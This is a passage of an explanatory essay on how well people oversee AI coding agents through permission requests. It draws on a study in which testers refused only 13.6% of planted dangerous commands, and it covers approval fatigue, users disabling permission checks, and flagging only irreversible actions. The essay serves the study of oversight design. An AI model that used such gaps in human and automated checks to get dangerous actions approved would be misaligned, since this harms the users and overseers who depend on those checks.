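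The comparison with plans is no more conclusive. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because it seems dangerous. A plan also gives them something they can understand and have opinions about, which a request to run a single command may not.

A test with a planted danger does show poor oversight. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a programming task, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In the earlier example, reviewers who anticipated errors perfectly but caught only 13.6% of them would correct 6.8 of the 50 errors, slightly fewer than reviewers who check at random and catch 70% of the errors in what they check.

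The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with constant requests wearing people down, but testers who clicked through 50 requests may also have been less careful from the start.

People might catch more dangerous commands on their own projects, where they would have to deal with a deleted database. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt users less. Still, the detection rate was so low that real users could do much better and still miss most dangerous commands.

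In the diagnosis study, people and software caught different things, but here the testers caught little that the automated check missed. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, the testers refused only six, or 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have meant dozens of interruptions per session. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still lets through 11% of dangerous actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

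When permission requests are frequent, people may also turn them off and so check fewer actions. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits among OpenAI's users.

People can still oversee an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

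That may be right, but the interruptions aren't good evidence that people catch dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but others were probably routine, such as telling the agent which file to use.

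A more promising approach is to ask people only about the actions where a mistake would matter most. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public programming interface appear to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent asked only about those, a user would see eight requests per 1,000 actions. OpenAI's system already works somewhat like this. Most actions stay within a restricted area and need no approval, software reviews the rest, and only a few in 10,000 wait for the user.

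Neither company has published a test of whether people catch more mistakes when they see fewer requests. The drop in the share caught from 17% to 5% over a session suggests they might, but 17% is still low, so the request itself would have to change too. For example, instead of showing a caseworker a line of code that calls the email program, the request could read "Send this letter, which gives the tenant 14 days to leave?" so that the caseworker has something to check.
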